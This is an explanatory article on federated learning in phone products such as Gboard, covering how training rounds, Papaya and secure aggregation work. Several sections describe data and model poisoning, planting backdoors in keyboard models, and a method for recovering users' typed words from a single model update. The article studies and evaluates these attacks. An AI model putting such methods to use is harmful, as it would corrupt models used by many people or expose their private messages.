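# Federated learning in consumer phone products and the security of the models it produces

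## How federated learning works and where a model can be attacked

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data held by many devices, while a service provider that should not see the raw data coordinates the process. Researchers at Google introduced the term in 2016. Google, Apple and Meta have since built federated systems for consumer phone products, and the best-documented one trains models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. A keyboard model trained on a few million phones can end up on many more, where it runs whenever someone types, so anyone who corrupted it would affect people who had no part in training it.

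### Models, parameters and training

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into a prediction. A next-word model takes the words someone has typed so far and returns a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and the keyboard suggests the few most likely words. A model's predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function, and keyboard models have millions of them.

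Training is the search for good parameter values. A training program runs the model on a batch of examples with known answers (such as "see you" followed by "tomorrow"), measures how far off the predictions were, and calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the error. It shifts each parameter slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. Engineers call this stochastic gradient descent. The trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy of the file and the code to run it has the model.

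### One round of training

Conventional training needs all the examples in one data centre. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed leaving them on the phones and sending the model out instead. Training then runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a long survey of the field, break a typical round into five steps:

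1. The server selects a cohort, the group of phones for this round, from those that have checked in. Phones typically check in only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi, so that training does not slow them down or drain the battery. The usual word for a participating device is a client.
2. Each client in the cohort downloads the current parameters and a training program.
3. The client runs the program on its own examples and ends up with slightly different parameters.
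4. It sends back the difference between the new parameters and the ones it received. This difference is its update. The server combines the updates into an average and may leave out phones that are too slow.
5. The server adds the average to the shared model and starts again with another cohort.

McMahan and colleagues named the procedure federated averaging. As a formula, one round is:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Σ (n_k/n) Δ_k

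Here w(t) and w(t+1) are the model's parameters at the start and end of round t. The letter k numbers the phones in the cohort. Phone k trains on n_k of the cohort's n examples, so n_k/n is its share of the data. Δ_k is phone k's update, and Σ means the server adds up the weighted updates of all the phones. McMahan and colleagues averaged the phones' complete models rather than their updates, which gives the same result because the shares add up to one.

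Suppose the model has a single parameter, currently at 2.00, and the cohort consists of three phones.

| Phone | Examples (n_k) | Share (n_k/n) | Parameter after local training | Update (Δ_k) | Share × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 2.60 | +0.60 | +0.06 |
| B | 30 | 0.3 | 2.20 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| C | 60 | 0.6 | 1.90 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The last column adds up to +0.06, so the shared parameter moves to 2.06. Phone A had the largest change before weighting, but it held only a tenth of the examples, so it moved the model no further than phone B did. A real round repeats this sum for every parameter in the model.

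McMahan and colleagues had each phone take many small steps of gradient descent before sending its parameters to the server, because uploads from phones are slow (they expected 1 MB/s or less) while a charging phone has computing power to spare. In their experiments, taking many steps per round instead of one cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

Every phone in a round starts from the same downloaded model because the starting parameters affect whether averaging works. McMahan and colleagues averaged two small models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 examples. The average was a bad model when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either model alone.

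### Why companies wanted it

The best data for improving a phone feature is often already on the phone. McMahan and colleagues gave the example of a keyboard, where public text is a poor substitute for what users type because people write differently in chats than on Wikipedia. Typed text also needs no labelling, since the next word a user enters is the word the model should have predicted. But it includes passwords, web addresses and private messages. In *Introducing TensorFlow Federated*, Google's announcement of its open-source software for federated learning, Ingerman and Ostrowski (2019) said the method was motivated by data that is "sensitive or expensive to centralize". McMahan and Ramage (2017) introduced the idea to the public in *Federated Learning*, promoting it as a way for phones to learn a shared model together while all the training data stayed on the device.

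An update can expose a user's data even though the examples stay on the phone. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that when a simple model has separate parameters for each word, the non-zero entries in an update can reveal exactly which words the user has entered. Many production systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of many updates, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result. But secure aggregation also prevents the server from checking individual updates for tampering or tracing a bad one to its sender. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) made this central to its case against the security of federated learning.

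### Phones and institutions

Organisations also use federated learning to train models together. Hospitals have used it on their separate medical records, and banks have used it to train fraud detectors on their separate payment data. The formula can be the same, but the conditions are very different. Avent and colleagues put the typical number of institutions at 2 to 100. Each can be identified, is almost always online and can take part in every round.

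For phones, their order-of-magnitude figures are a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Google's engineers reported in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) that their production system was mature enough to train over tens of millions of real devices. If the server draws 1,000 phones at random from ten million in each of 1,000 rounds, a given phone takes part 0.1 times on average, so most phones never take part.

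One dishonest hospital among ten could interfere in every training round, but one dishonest phone among millions may never be selected for one. An attack that works among ten clients may therefore fail against a phone product such as a keyboard.

### The 2016 definition and the 2024 definition

In federated learning, as McMahan and colleagues defined it, each client has a training set that it never uploads. The client computes an update to the shared model and sends only that update to the server.

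Eight years later, *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, proposed a new definition. Many clients still solve a machine-learning problem together under a service provider's coordination. A complete system should let the clients keep full control over their data, which computations may use it, and how anonymous the results are, and it should give users appropriate transparency and control. The definition no longer depends on where the training runs, a change the paper summarizes as "prioritizing privacy principles over computation placement". The principles are that users can see and control what happens to their data, each party to the computation gets as little of it as possible, published results reveal nothing unique to one person, and outsiders can verify these claims.

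The change was made because network and device limits had kept federated models to roughly 10 to 20 million parameters, far smaller than current language models, and because users had little way to check what the server did with their contributions. Daly, Eichner and colleagues wanted phones to upload encrypted data to trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that shields data from the machine's own operator and can prove which program is running. Google has since put such a system into production. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that phones upload encrypted training data once, and that servers then do all the training of the Gboard models it describes.

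This is not federated learning by the 2016 definition, because the training data leaves the phone. Google's researchers widened the term while they were designing the system that needed the wider definition. Still, one name can reasonably cover both arrangements, since each trains one shared model from many people's data under a provider that should not see that data. The privacy claim used to rest on the location of the data and now rests on hardware and published code. A phone that uploads examples can still send false examples, but it has no model update to falsify.

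### Training, release and use

Federated learning gives attackers a new way to interfere with a model during training. Strangers' phones contribute to the model and the provider cannot inspect their data, so an attacker could take part using phones he owns or has infected with malware. An attacker who broke into the server that averages the phones' contributions could alter the model without controlling any phones, though Avent and colleagues treat that problem as much the same for models trained in an ordinary data centre.

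Release is the step that turns a trained model into a working feature. Users do not see predictions from the versions sent to phones during training. Engineers choose a candidate, test it, compare it with the previous model on some users' phones, and roll it out in stages so that they can withdraw a bad model early. A model corrupted during training harms users only if it passes these checks. An attacker might also target the release itself by replacing the model file on its way to the phones.

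Once the feature is live and in use, an attacker can leave the parameters unchanged and look for inputs that the model gets wrong. This search is much easier with a copy of the model. Copies are not hard to get, because the server sends the current parameters to every participant during training, and the finished model is on every user's phone after release.

### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks on machine learning. For predictive models such as a keyboard's, it covers poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks. Poisoning happens during training, and evasion happens during use. In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to get people's data out of a model or its training without corrupting the model.

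Data poisoning means corrupting a model by feeding false or chosen examples into its training. Suppose phone A in the table above had held false examples. The training program would have run on them as usual, but the update might have been +1.50 instead of +0.60, and the shared parameter would then have been 2.15 instead of 2.06.

In model poisoning, a term Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced, the attacker takes control of the phone's software and replaces the update computed from its data with a manipulated one, without having to alter the training examples. If phone A sends +10, the shared parameter becomes 3.00, although phone A has only a tenth of the data. The formula alone sets no limit on the size of Δ_k. Systems with differential privacy do, and much of the dispute over these attacks is about how much that limit helps.

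False examples also reach the averaging step as an update, so model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but they knew of no formal result. Data poisoning is easier, however, because an attacker can type nonsense into a phone instead of rewriting its software. They expected that many more clients might be able to do this.

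An attacker can poison a model to lower its accuracy for everyone, which is called an untargeted attack, or to plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. For example, a keyboard might suggest one company's name after a certain phrase. Backdoors are harder for engineers to notice than untargeted attacks because a good backdoor hardly changes the accuracy figures they check before release.

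Adversarial examples are the standard form of evasion, and attackers use them against the finished model. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model get it wrong, such as a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that an adversarial example exploits the boundaries a model already draws between categories, whereas a backdoor shifts those boundaries. An attacker using adversarial examples has to give the model an altered input each time. The backdoors that most worried the researchers need nothing further from the attacker after training, because an ordinary user can trigger one by typing an ordinary sentence.

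## Consumer products that have used federated learning

Google's keyboard, Gboard, has by far the fullest public record of any phone product that has used federated learning, because the engineers who built its models published papers about them. The evidence for Google's other products is usually a blog post or a help page. Apple and Meta have described their systems but disclosed much less about which features depend on them. The public record includes both models that companies launched and models that they only tested on some users. An attacker who corrupted a test model would reach only the people in the trial.

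### Search suggestions in Gboard

Google was still testing federated learning when McMahan and Ramage introduced it to the public in April 2017 (Android Authority, *Google testing new way to learn from your data while protecting privacy*, 2017). The first Gboard model with a full published account determines whether the keyboard should offer a web search. For example, someone who types "Let's eat at Charlie's" may see a suggestion to search for nearby restaurants of that name.

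*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes the two models behind this feature. The first, which Google trained on its own servers, matches the typed text against a list of known people, places and things, and suggests a search. The second, which Google trained on users' phones, estimates how likely the user is to click on the suggestion, and the keyboard hides any suggestion that scores below a threshold. For training, the phone records whether the user clicked or ignored each suggestion shown, along with details such as the hour, the day of the week and how often that user clicked on earlier suggestions.

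The first version that Yang and colleagues gave to live users showed 67.33% as many suggestions as before and kept 77.11% of the clicks. The click-through rate, which is clicks divided by suggestions shown, therefore rose by about 14.5% (0.7711 / 0.6733 ≈ 1.145). Their third version raised the rate by 51.5% and kept 82% of the clicks, which means it hid almost half of the suggestions. Yang and colleagues described training, evaluating and launching these models in sequence, so the system was a real product and not only a trial.

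The team could not look at the training data, so they checked the first model by reading its parameters. They could do this because it was a logistic regression, a simple model in which each parameter is the weight of one known feature. One feature had zero weight over most of its range, which showed the engineers that they had set the range too wide. They had also restricted training to phones set to US or Canadian English, but this unintentionally included many phones in and around India that have US English as their default setting.

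### Next-word prediction in Gboard

Gboard originally predicted the next word with an n-gram model, in effect a large table of short word sequences and their frequencies. After a user typed "I love you", the keyboard looked for the longest stored sequence that matched the end of the text and suggested the words that most often followed it. The main English table held 1.25 million sequences of up to five words, and Gboard added smaller tables built from the user's own typing history and contacts.

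In *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*, Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) tried a recurrent neural network instead. Such a network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the earlier words, so it has no fixed five-word limit. Theirs had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1.4 million parameters, more than two-thirds of which represented the vocabulary. It had to be small because users expect a keyboard to respond within about 20 milliseconds, even on a cheap phone. The file sent to phones was 1.4 megabytes.

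The team trained the same network twice from random parameters, once on a server and once with federated learning, to separate the effect of the network from that of federated training. The server version learned from about 7.5 billion sentences that US users had typed in Google apps and agreed to share. The federated version learned from 600 million sentences on 1.5 million phones, over 3,000 rounds that took four or five days. The team compared both with the n-gram model. Their main measure was recall, the percentage of words the model predicted correctly. Top-1 recall counts only the keyboard's first suggestion, and top-3 recall counts any of the three it displays.

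| Test | N-gram model | Network trained on servers | Network trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged text, top-1 recall | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Logged text, top-3 recall | 22.1% | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| Text stored on phones, top-1 recall | 12.5% ± 0.2 | 15.0% ± 0.5 | 15.8% ± 0.3 |
| Live use, top-1 recall | 5.24% ± 0.02 | 5.76% ± 0.03 | 5.82% ± 0.03 |
| Live use, top-3 recall | 11.05% ± 0.03 | 13.63% ± 0.04 | 13.75% ± 0.03 |
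| Live use, suggestions clicked | 2.13% ± 0.03 | 2.36% ± 0.03 | 2.35% ± 0.03 |

The live figures are lower partly because people often open the keyboard without typing anything, and the suggestions they see still count.

Most of the improvement came from replacing the n-gram model with a neural network. In live use, the server-trained network raised top-1 recall by about 10%, and training the network on phones added about 1% more. The two networks drew the same share of clicks, within the margin of error. On logged text the server version was very slightly ahead, as expected, since it had been trained on similar text. Hard and colleagues cautioned that the comparison was not exact because they had used different variants of gradient descent for the two networks. They did establish that a keyboard model could be at least as good without Google collecting the text, and the federated version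 reached that quality with less than a tenth as many sentences.

The live results come from a subset of Gboard users, but Daly and colleagues later listed the model among those Google had deployed on Android. Google has since replaced its early federated models, including this one.

Google's researchers also trained n-gram models on phones. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* compares these with server-trained n-gram models on tens of millions of keyboard users, in American English and Brazilian Portuguese. This is good evidence of a very large trial, but it doesn't establish that Google launched the models.

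### Emoji and new words

Gboard's emoji suggestions reached production. In *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard*, Ramaswamy, Mathews and colleagues (2019) trained a network that chooses among 100 emoji and also judges whether to offer one. For example, someone may well want an emoji after "Congrats to you", but not after "Congrats to". They started with a next-word model they had also trained on phones, then trained it further on phones in the United States and Canada.

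The best federated model's first choice of emoji was right 25.6% of the time, compared with 23.9% for the best server-trained model. The server-trained model was better at judging when to offer an emoji, scoring 0.898 against 0.863 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers could calculate that score only on logged snippets, which were less like ordinary typing than the text on people's phones. In a live test, both models led people to share more emoji, and the federated model had the larger effect.

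Published methods for finding new words began with training a model and later moved to counting. A keyboard cannot suggest a word that is missing from its vocabulary, and may "correct" it to something else. Chen, Mathews and colleagues (2019), in *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words*, trained a model on phones to spell such words letter by letter. Engineers could then generate words at random from the finished model on a server, and the words that came up most often were likely to be ones that many people typed.

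Chen and colleagues first simulated this with public Reddit comments, where they could check the model's output. Of the 100,000 most frequent words in 100 million generated words, about 91% occurred in the comments, and the model recovered about 81% of the 100,000 most common missing words. They could not make this check on real phones in the United States, Brazil and Indonesia, because the typed words stayed on the phones. There the model produced names in the news at the time, such as "kavanaugh" and "khabib", but also typing errors and a good deal of profanity. They reported these live experiments but did not claim a launch.

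*Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find common words missing from Gboard's vocabulary without using a trained model. A server builds up the words one character at a time. Once it finds that many people type words beginning with "COV", it requests the next character from a new group of phones, and a phone whose owner typed "COVID-19" sends "COVI". The phone mixes this answer with randomly chosen ones, and sometimes leaves the true answer out, so that nobody can be sure what its owner typed. The process used 500,000 phones for each of 15 character positions and went through all the positions twice, for a total of 15 million phones.

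The words Google found, which included "dragonborn", "srry" and "yayyy", accounted for 16.8% of the unknown words that a separate test group typed. Google calls this kind of work federated analytics, because phones help compute a statistic and no model's parameters change. It is related to federated learning in practice, since engineers can add the words to the vocabulary of their language models. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) presents the work as a way to improve those models. Google has continued to use counting to find new words, and Google Research published another post about it, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, in March 2025. An attacker could still use fake phones to report an invented word, but would have no model update to manipulate.

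### Gboard's models since 2022

Google's early federated keyboard models had no formal privacy guarantee. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first production model with one was a next-word model for Spanish, launched in February 2022. A year later Google was using differential privacy widely for ten language varieties, including US, British and Indian English, French, German and Russian. Some of these models suggested the next word, some completed whole phrases, and others ranked candidates for what a user had meant to type.

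Google measures the strength of these guarantees with a number, ρ. The smaller ρ is, the less one person's data can change the model. The Spanish model had a ρ of 0.81, and an early US English model had a ρ of 1.31. In June 2023 Google launched a US English model with a ρ of 0.25. This was also Google's first language model to combine differential privacy with secure aggregation. Zhang and colleagues reported that users picked its suggestions as often as the previous model's.

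Google also used federated learning to train a Gboard model with only about 1,000 parameters, which helps decide when the keyboard should correct individual key presses. Google trained it with secure aggregation and launched it for English users.

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, July 2025) stated that every Gboard production language model trained on user data now used federated learning with differential privacy. Google had achieved this by launching dozens of new models and replacing all the older ones. The statement covers the small models that work while people type. Gboard's proofreading feature runs on a large language model, which Google adapts to phone typing with synthetic text, meaning text that another model wrote. Federated training influences this feature indirectly, because Google has used small models trained on phones to identify the synthetic examples that most resemble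 real typing, and has given those examples more weight.

The same post reports improvements of 3% to 13% in unnamed "key production metrics". Xu and Zhang credit these to the further training that adapts a small general model to the way people type on phones, rather than to differential privacy. Differential privacy adds noise, and the usual difficulty is keeping that noise from making the model worse. Zhang and colleagues found almost no change in quality between their first private US English model and its non-private predecessor, and they needed preliminary training on public web text to achieve that.

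The newest Gboard models come from the system in which phones upload encrypted examples and Google's servers do the training. Daly and colleagues tested English models from this system on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The best model had a ρ of 0.215, while the production model had 0.641 on a comparable calculation. People typed at the same speed with both models and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

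### Google's other phone features

Smart Text Selection, an Android feature dating from 2017, selects a whole address or phone number when a user taps part of it. Google originally trained it on addresses and similar items taken from web pages and inserted into random text. *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning* (Hartmann, 2021) announced that Google had replaced this method with training on phones. Whenever a user corrects the suggested selection, the correction gives the phone a training example of what the model should have selected.

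According to Hartmann's post, the first federated models made essentially random predictions, and the engineers could not inspect the training data to find out why. They located the bugs by collecting summary figures from the phones, such as the number of examples and the accuracy for each type of item. The working models typically improved accuracy on selections of several words by 5% to 7%, and on addresses by 8% to 20%, depending on the language. Google deployed the new models to Android users, and the same method worked in Japanese without special adjustment.

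Google says on a help page that Google Messages, its Android texting app, uses federated technology to improve its suggestions, including Smart Reply, which proposes short answers to incoming messages. Google combines the updates from thousands of phones under secure aggregation. The setting is on by default. Daly and colleagues cite the page, which they date to 2020, as their evidence that Google has deployed federated learning for Smart Reply. The page gives no accuracy figures, so it provides very little evidence of how well the feature works.

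Google Assistant uses a small model on the phone to detect the words "Hey Google". The Assistant sometimes wakes up by mistake and sometimes fails to wake up. Google says on its Assistant help page that it now uses federated learning to reduce both errors. The phone keeps recordings of activations and near-activations and learns from them locally. The change dates from around March 2021, when the news report *Google Assistant is Learning to Limit Accidental Activation on Android* was published. 9to5Google reported that the option was off by default, which would have made the pool of participants much smaller than for Messages.

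Speech recognition in general is a less certain case. Google lists federated learning as one of three broad methods its speech team uses, and on the same page mentions Assistant, dictation in Gboard and automatic captions in Google Meet as products that involve speech recognition. This does not establish that the team trained the Meet captions on people's devices.

### Apple and Meta

*Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes Apple's system. Daly and colleagues at Google summarise it as a federated learning system for consumer devices that led to models used in Siri, for personalised speech recognition, and in QuickType, Apple's keyboard.

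Apple originally built the system for evaluation and tuning, the two jobs named in the paper's title, and added the training of neural networks later. In federated tuning, phones try out different settings for an existing personalisation method and report how well each one worked. Apple then chooses the settings that did best. Someone who controlled many phones might be able to push Apple towards a bad choice, but this would give them much less control than changing any of a model's millions of parameters. Statements that "Siri uses federated learning" rarely distinguish tuning from training. The claim about Siri has a real source, but it provides less information about what an attacker could change than the papers on Gboard do.

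Apple's later work also uses "federated learning" broadly. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for both collecting statistics and training models. The paper often uses the term for either, as a footnote explains, so a reader who skips the footnote could mistake collecting statistics for training a model. The main example of training is a next-word model that learns from what users type, and the examples of statistics include how often an app produces each kind of error.

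Meta's system is called Papaya, and Huba, Nguyen and colleagues described it in 2022. It differs from Google's early system mainly in letting phones send their updates whenever they finish, instead of in synchronised rounds. Daly and colleagues discuss Papaya's design and name Apple products that use federated learning, but they name no Meta product that uses the resulting models. This is good evidence that Meta built federated learning for phones, but it doesn't show that any particular feature of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp depends on it.

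### Photo classification

Introductions to federated learning often give photo classification as an example, alongside keyboards. The example goes back to the 2016 paper in which McMahan and colleagues proposed the method. They suggested using it for language models for typing and speech, and for image models that could, for instance, predict which photos a person would look at again or share. They also ran experiments on standard collections of small images, but they did not claim that Google had trained a photo model on users' phones.

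A later Apple paper that sounds closer to the claim, *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* (2023), explains how Apple learns what people tend to photograph at popular places, so that its Photos app can choose a better picture to represent a visit. Each phone already has a model that recognises types of scene. The phone reports a place and a scene type in a disguised form, and Apple combines the reports from many phones into a table of counts. This is federated analytics, like Google's search for new words, because the phones do not train the model that recognises the scenes.

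Google has one documented use of images in federated learning. Google says on a help page that when a user turns on a setting to improve how Assistant activates, the device stores images, voice recordings and transcripts for up to 63 days. Assistant learns from all three and sends Google a summary of the changes to its model. The purpose is to judge when Assistant should activate, and nothing on the help page suggests that it sorts or labels anyone's photos.

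The documented photo-related uses are Apple's private counting of scene types and Google's use of images to tune Assistant's activation. The claim that Google or Apple trains a photo classifier across users' phones appears to come from repetition of the 2016 example. A large share of the published attacks on federated learning target image classifiers. These experiments can show how an attack works, but they do not resemble any phone product that a company is known to have launched.

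### How attack papers cite these products

Researchers who attack federated learning often point to deployed products to show that the danger is real. In their 2018 paper on backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues motivated their work with image classifiers and next-word predictors on smartphones, and they attacked one model of each kind. The word predictor was a fair choice because Google had announced its Gboard trial in 2017. Hard and colleagues published their results from Gboard a few months after the backdoor paper. Image classification had only been suggested as a use for federated learning, in 2016.

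The attack papers also argued, in part, that secure aggregation would hide a malicious update from the server, but Gboard's first published models did not use it. Yang and colleagues state this for search suggestions, and Hard and colleagues acknowledge that users had to trust the server not to scrutinise individual updates. Google did not launch a Gboard language model with secure aggregation until June 2023. Before then it could in principle have checked each phone's update for tampering, although Zhang and colleagues say that its service neither logs individual updates nor gives anyone access to them. The argument applied better to Smart Text Selection and Google Messages, which used secure aggregation, but attack papers cite them far less often than Gboard.

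Yang and colleagues at Google cited the backdoor paper in 2018 as work on "threat actors" in federated learning, but did not discuss whether it applied to the model they were launching.

Suliman and Leith (2022) relied on Gboard even more directly in *Two Models are Better than One*, using its next-word model to show that they could recover the words a user had typed and even their order. They argued that this was an obvious concern because Gboard was in production, and they were right. In October 2022 Google was still some months from having differential privacy in most of its major languages. That protection would not have prevented their attack anyway, because the attack works on what a single phone sends back, and Google added noise only after the server had combined the updates. Secure aggregation does address the attack, provided that the server follows the protocol.

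Suliman and Leith's attack also requires access to an individual phone's update, which in practice only Google or an intruder in its servers would have. They attacked privacy by recovering a user's words from an update, and did not try to change what the keyboard would suggest to anyone else. Their paper is evidence that Gboard was a real federated product with real weaknesses, but it does not show that a stranger with a few phones could corrupt the model.

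## How a production training run works, from phone to finished model

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* describes the system Google used for years to train its phone models. At the time of the paper, the system served about 10 million active phones a day across several applications, with up to 10,000 taking part at once. Most of Google's later additions protect the phones' updates from the company's own servers, and in its newest system phones no longer compute updates.

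### Which phones take part

Each app that uses federated learning keeps a store of training examples on the phone. For search suggestions, this could be a small database of the suggestions shown and whether the user accepted them. Google's engineers advised app developers to encrypt the store, limit its size and delete old examples after a set time.

Android starts the training software only when the phone is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Daly and colleagues add that the phone must have enough battery. If the owner picks up the phone during training, the software stops and that phone drops out of the round. In 2019 Google also restricted training to phones with a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory.

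Requiring phones to be idle, charging and on an unmetered network affects whose typing the model learns from. In one mostly American population, four times as many phones took part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest, because phones tend to be idle and charging at night. In some countries, most people rarely have access to an unmetered network. The engineers acknowledged that this could bias a model, but they had not seen it cause a problem in practice. They relied on tests with live users to reveal any.

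An eligible phone contacts the server and sends the name of the model it can help train. The engineers wanted phones to take part anonymously, so the server does not require a user account. Instead, it uses device attestation, a check that the phone's hardware and software are genuine.

### One round on Google's system

Tens of thousands of phones may check in during a given period, but the 2019 system typically needed only a few hundred per round. The server picks these phones at random and tells the others when to try again. It suggests similar times when few phones are eligible for a model, so that enough arrive together, and spreads the times out when many are eligible, to avoid too many checking in at once.

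Each selected phone downloads a checkpoint, which holds the model's current parameters, and a plan. The plan specifies which stored examples to use, how to divide them into batches and how many times to go through them. The server accepts a new plan only if other engineers have reviewed its code, it has passed tests in simulation and its memory use stays within a safe range. The plan must also work on every version of the training software it is meant to support, since some phones run software many months old.

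After training, the phone returns its number of examples, n_k, and its update multiplied by that number, n_kΔ_k. The server sums each quantity across the cohort, then divides the total of the weighted updates by the total number of examples to get the weighted average used in federated averaging. It adds the reports in memory as they arrive and never writes an individual update to disk, so there is no archive of updates for an intruder to steal.

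Between 6% and 10% of phones dropped out of an average round because of computing errors, network failures or an owner who started using the phone. The server therefore selects about 30% more phones than it needs. To get 300 reports, it might select 390 phones, close the round when the 300th report arrives and turn the rest away. If too few phones report before the time limit, the server abandons the round and leaves the model unchanged.

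In a log of almost 1.5 million training sessions, 75% ended with an accepted upload and 2% were cut short. In another 22%, the phone finished training but reported after the round had closed, so its work was wasted.

A successful round produces a new checkpoint. For Gboard's first federated next-word model, a round took two or three minutes, and the whole run took about seven times as long as training the same network in a data centre. The server can also send out plans that test the model. Phones then run the current checkpoint on examples they have kept out of training and report how well it did. Engineers use these scores to choose which checkpoint becomes the release candidate.

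### Papaya: phones report independently

A round cannot finish until enough phones have reported, so slow phones hold up fast ones. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) measured this delay on Meta's system. When the server waited for all 1,000 phones in a cohort, the average round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed to train.

Google's solution is to select extra phones and ignore the slowest. But a phone is often slow because it has many examples to work through, so the server tends to discard updates from the heaviest users.

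Papaya can train a model without rounds. In the main experiments, the server kept up to 1,300 phones training at once. Whenever one finished or failed, another took its place, and the server changed the shared model after every 100 updates. The model may therefore have changed by the time a phone uploads its update. If a phone downloads version 10 and uploads its update when the server is at version 13, the update has a staleness of 3. The server considers staleness when it weights the update.

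Huba and colleagues compared the methods by training a language model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to what people typed.

| Method | Perplexity, all users | Perplexity, users with the most data (99th percentile) | Training time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, waiting for every phone | 68.38 | 47.82 | 130.60 |
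| Rounds, ignoring the slowest phones | 72.97 | 73.24 | 18.63 |
| Independent reports | 57.32 | 38.51 | 18.28 |

Ignoring slow phones made training seven times faster, but the model became much worse for the people who typed most. Letting phones report independently was just as fast without this penalty. With the largest numbers of phones training at once, it reached a given quality about five times as fast as rounds that ignored the slowest phones. Huba and colleagues attributed about half of the speed-up to avoiding the bias caused by ignoring slow phones, and the other half to changing the model after every 100 updates instead of every 1,000.

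### What an update reveals

In both systems, a server that can read a phone's update can work out what the phone's owner typed, as Suliman and Leith showed for Gboard. They extracted the next-word model from the app, trained it on known text messages to produce the update a phone would send, and tried to recover the messages.

They assumed an "honest-but-curious" attacker, who runs the training procedure correctly but studies everything that arrives. This attacker knows the model's design, its parameters before training and one user's parameters afterwards. A stranger on the same Wi-Fi network could not get that user's parameters, because the phone encrypts its connection to the server.

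The attack uses the last layer of the model, where each of the 9,502 words in the vocabulary has a parameter that makes the word more or less likely in every context. One step of gradient descent changes that parameter by

change = η × (times the user typed the word − total probability the model gave it)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and the total runs over every position in the text. If the user typed a word once and the model had thought it unlikely, the bracket is close to 1. If the user never typed the word, the bracket is slightly below zero. The attacker therefore subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and looks at the signs.

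Suliman and Leith trained the model on the sentence "learning online is not so private" with a learning rate of 0.001. The parameters for those six words changed by 0.000994 to 0.000998. Every other word's parameter moved in the opposite direction.

This gives the words but not their order. To find the order, the attacker starts the altered model with one recovered word and has it repeatedly predict the next, choosing only from the recovered words, until it has built a sentence. The attacker repeats this for each starting word, then keeps the sentences to which the original model assigned a low probability and the altered model assigns a much higher one.

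Suliman and Leith tested sets of 16 to 256 four-word messages from a collection of American English texts. They scored word recovery by F1, which combines the share of typed words the attack found with the share of its findings that were correct. They charted the scores instead of stating an overall rate, and reported that recovery stayed high for every set size and length of training. The main limit was that the attack cannot recover names or slang outside the model's vocabulary. Earlier attempts to recover text from updates had generally found no more than half the words.

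Recovering whole sentences depended more on the conditions. Sentence recovery improved as the simulated phone went through its messages 50, 100 and then 1,000 times, but phones in Meta's experiments went through theirs only once. After a single pass, Suliman and Leith could sometimes rebuild sentences well by exaggerating the update before using it. There is therefore stronger evidence that an ordinary update exposes someone's words than that it exposes complete messages.

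Adding random noise on the phone was also tested, but noise strong enough to defeat the attack ruined the model. In one test with weaker noise, the attack produced about 600 words. Only about 300 were real, but these had larger changes, and a simple cut-off separated most of them from the rest.

### Secure aggregation with three phones

The server needs only the sum of the updates, so secure aggregation hides each phone's individual update. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel out in the sum.

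In the earlier example of federated averaging, phone A had 10 examples and an update of +0.60, so it contributes 10 × 0.60 = 6. Phone B contributes 30 × 0.20 = 6, and phone C contributes 60 × (−0.10) = −6. Suppose A and B agree on the mask 25, A and C on 40, and B and C on 11.

| Phone | True contribution | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | +25 +40 | 71 |
| B | 6 | −25 +11 | −8 |
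| C | −6 | −40 −11 | −57 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives 71, −8 and −57 and adds them to get 6. It gets the total number of examples, 100, in the same way. Dividing 6 by 100 gives a change of 0.06, the same as before.

With masks this small, the server could still guess something about each contribution. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, as hours do on a clock, and chooses masks from the full range. A masked number is then equally likely to be any value in that range, whatever the true contribution was.

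Phones that drop out complicate this. If A loses its connection before uploading, the server has only −8 and −57, which add up to −65, but B and C's true total is 0. The error comes from the masks they share with A. To allow for dropouts, the phones exchange pieces of their secrets beforehand. If enough phones remain, the server can use their pieces to rebuild A's shared masks and remove them.

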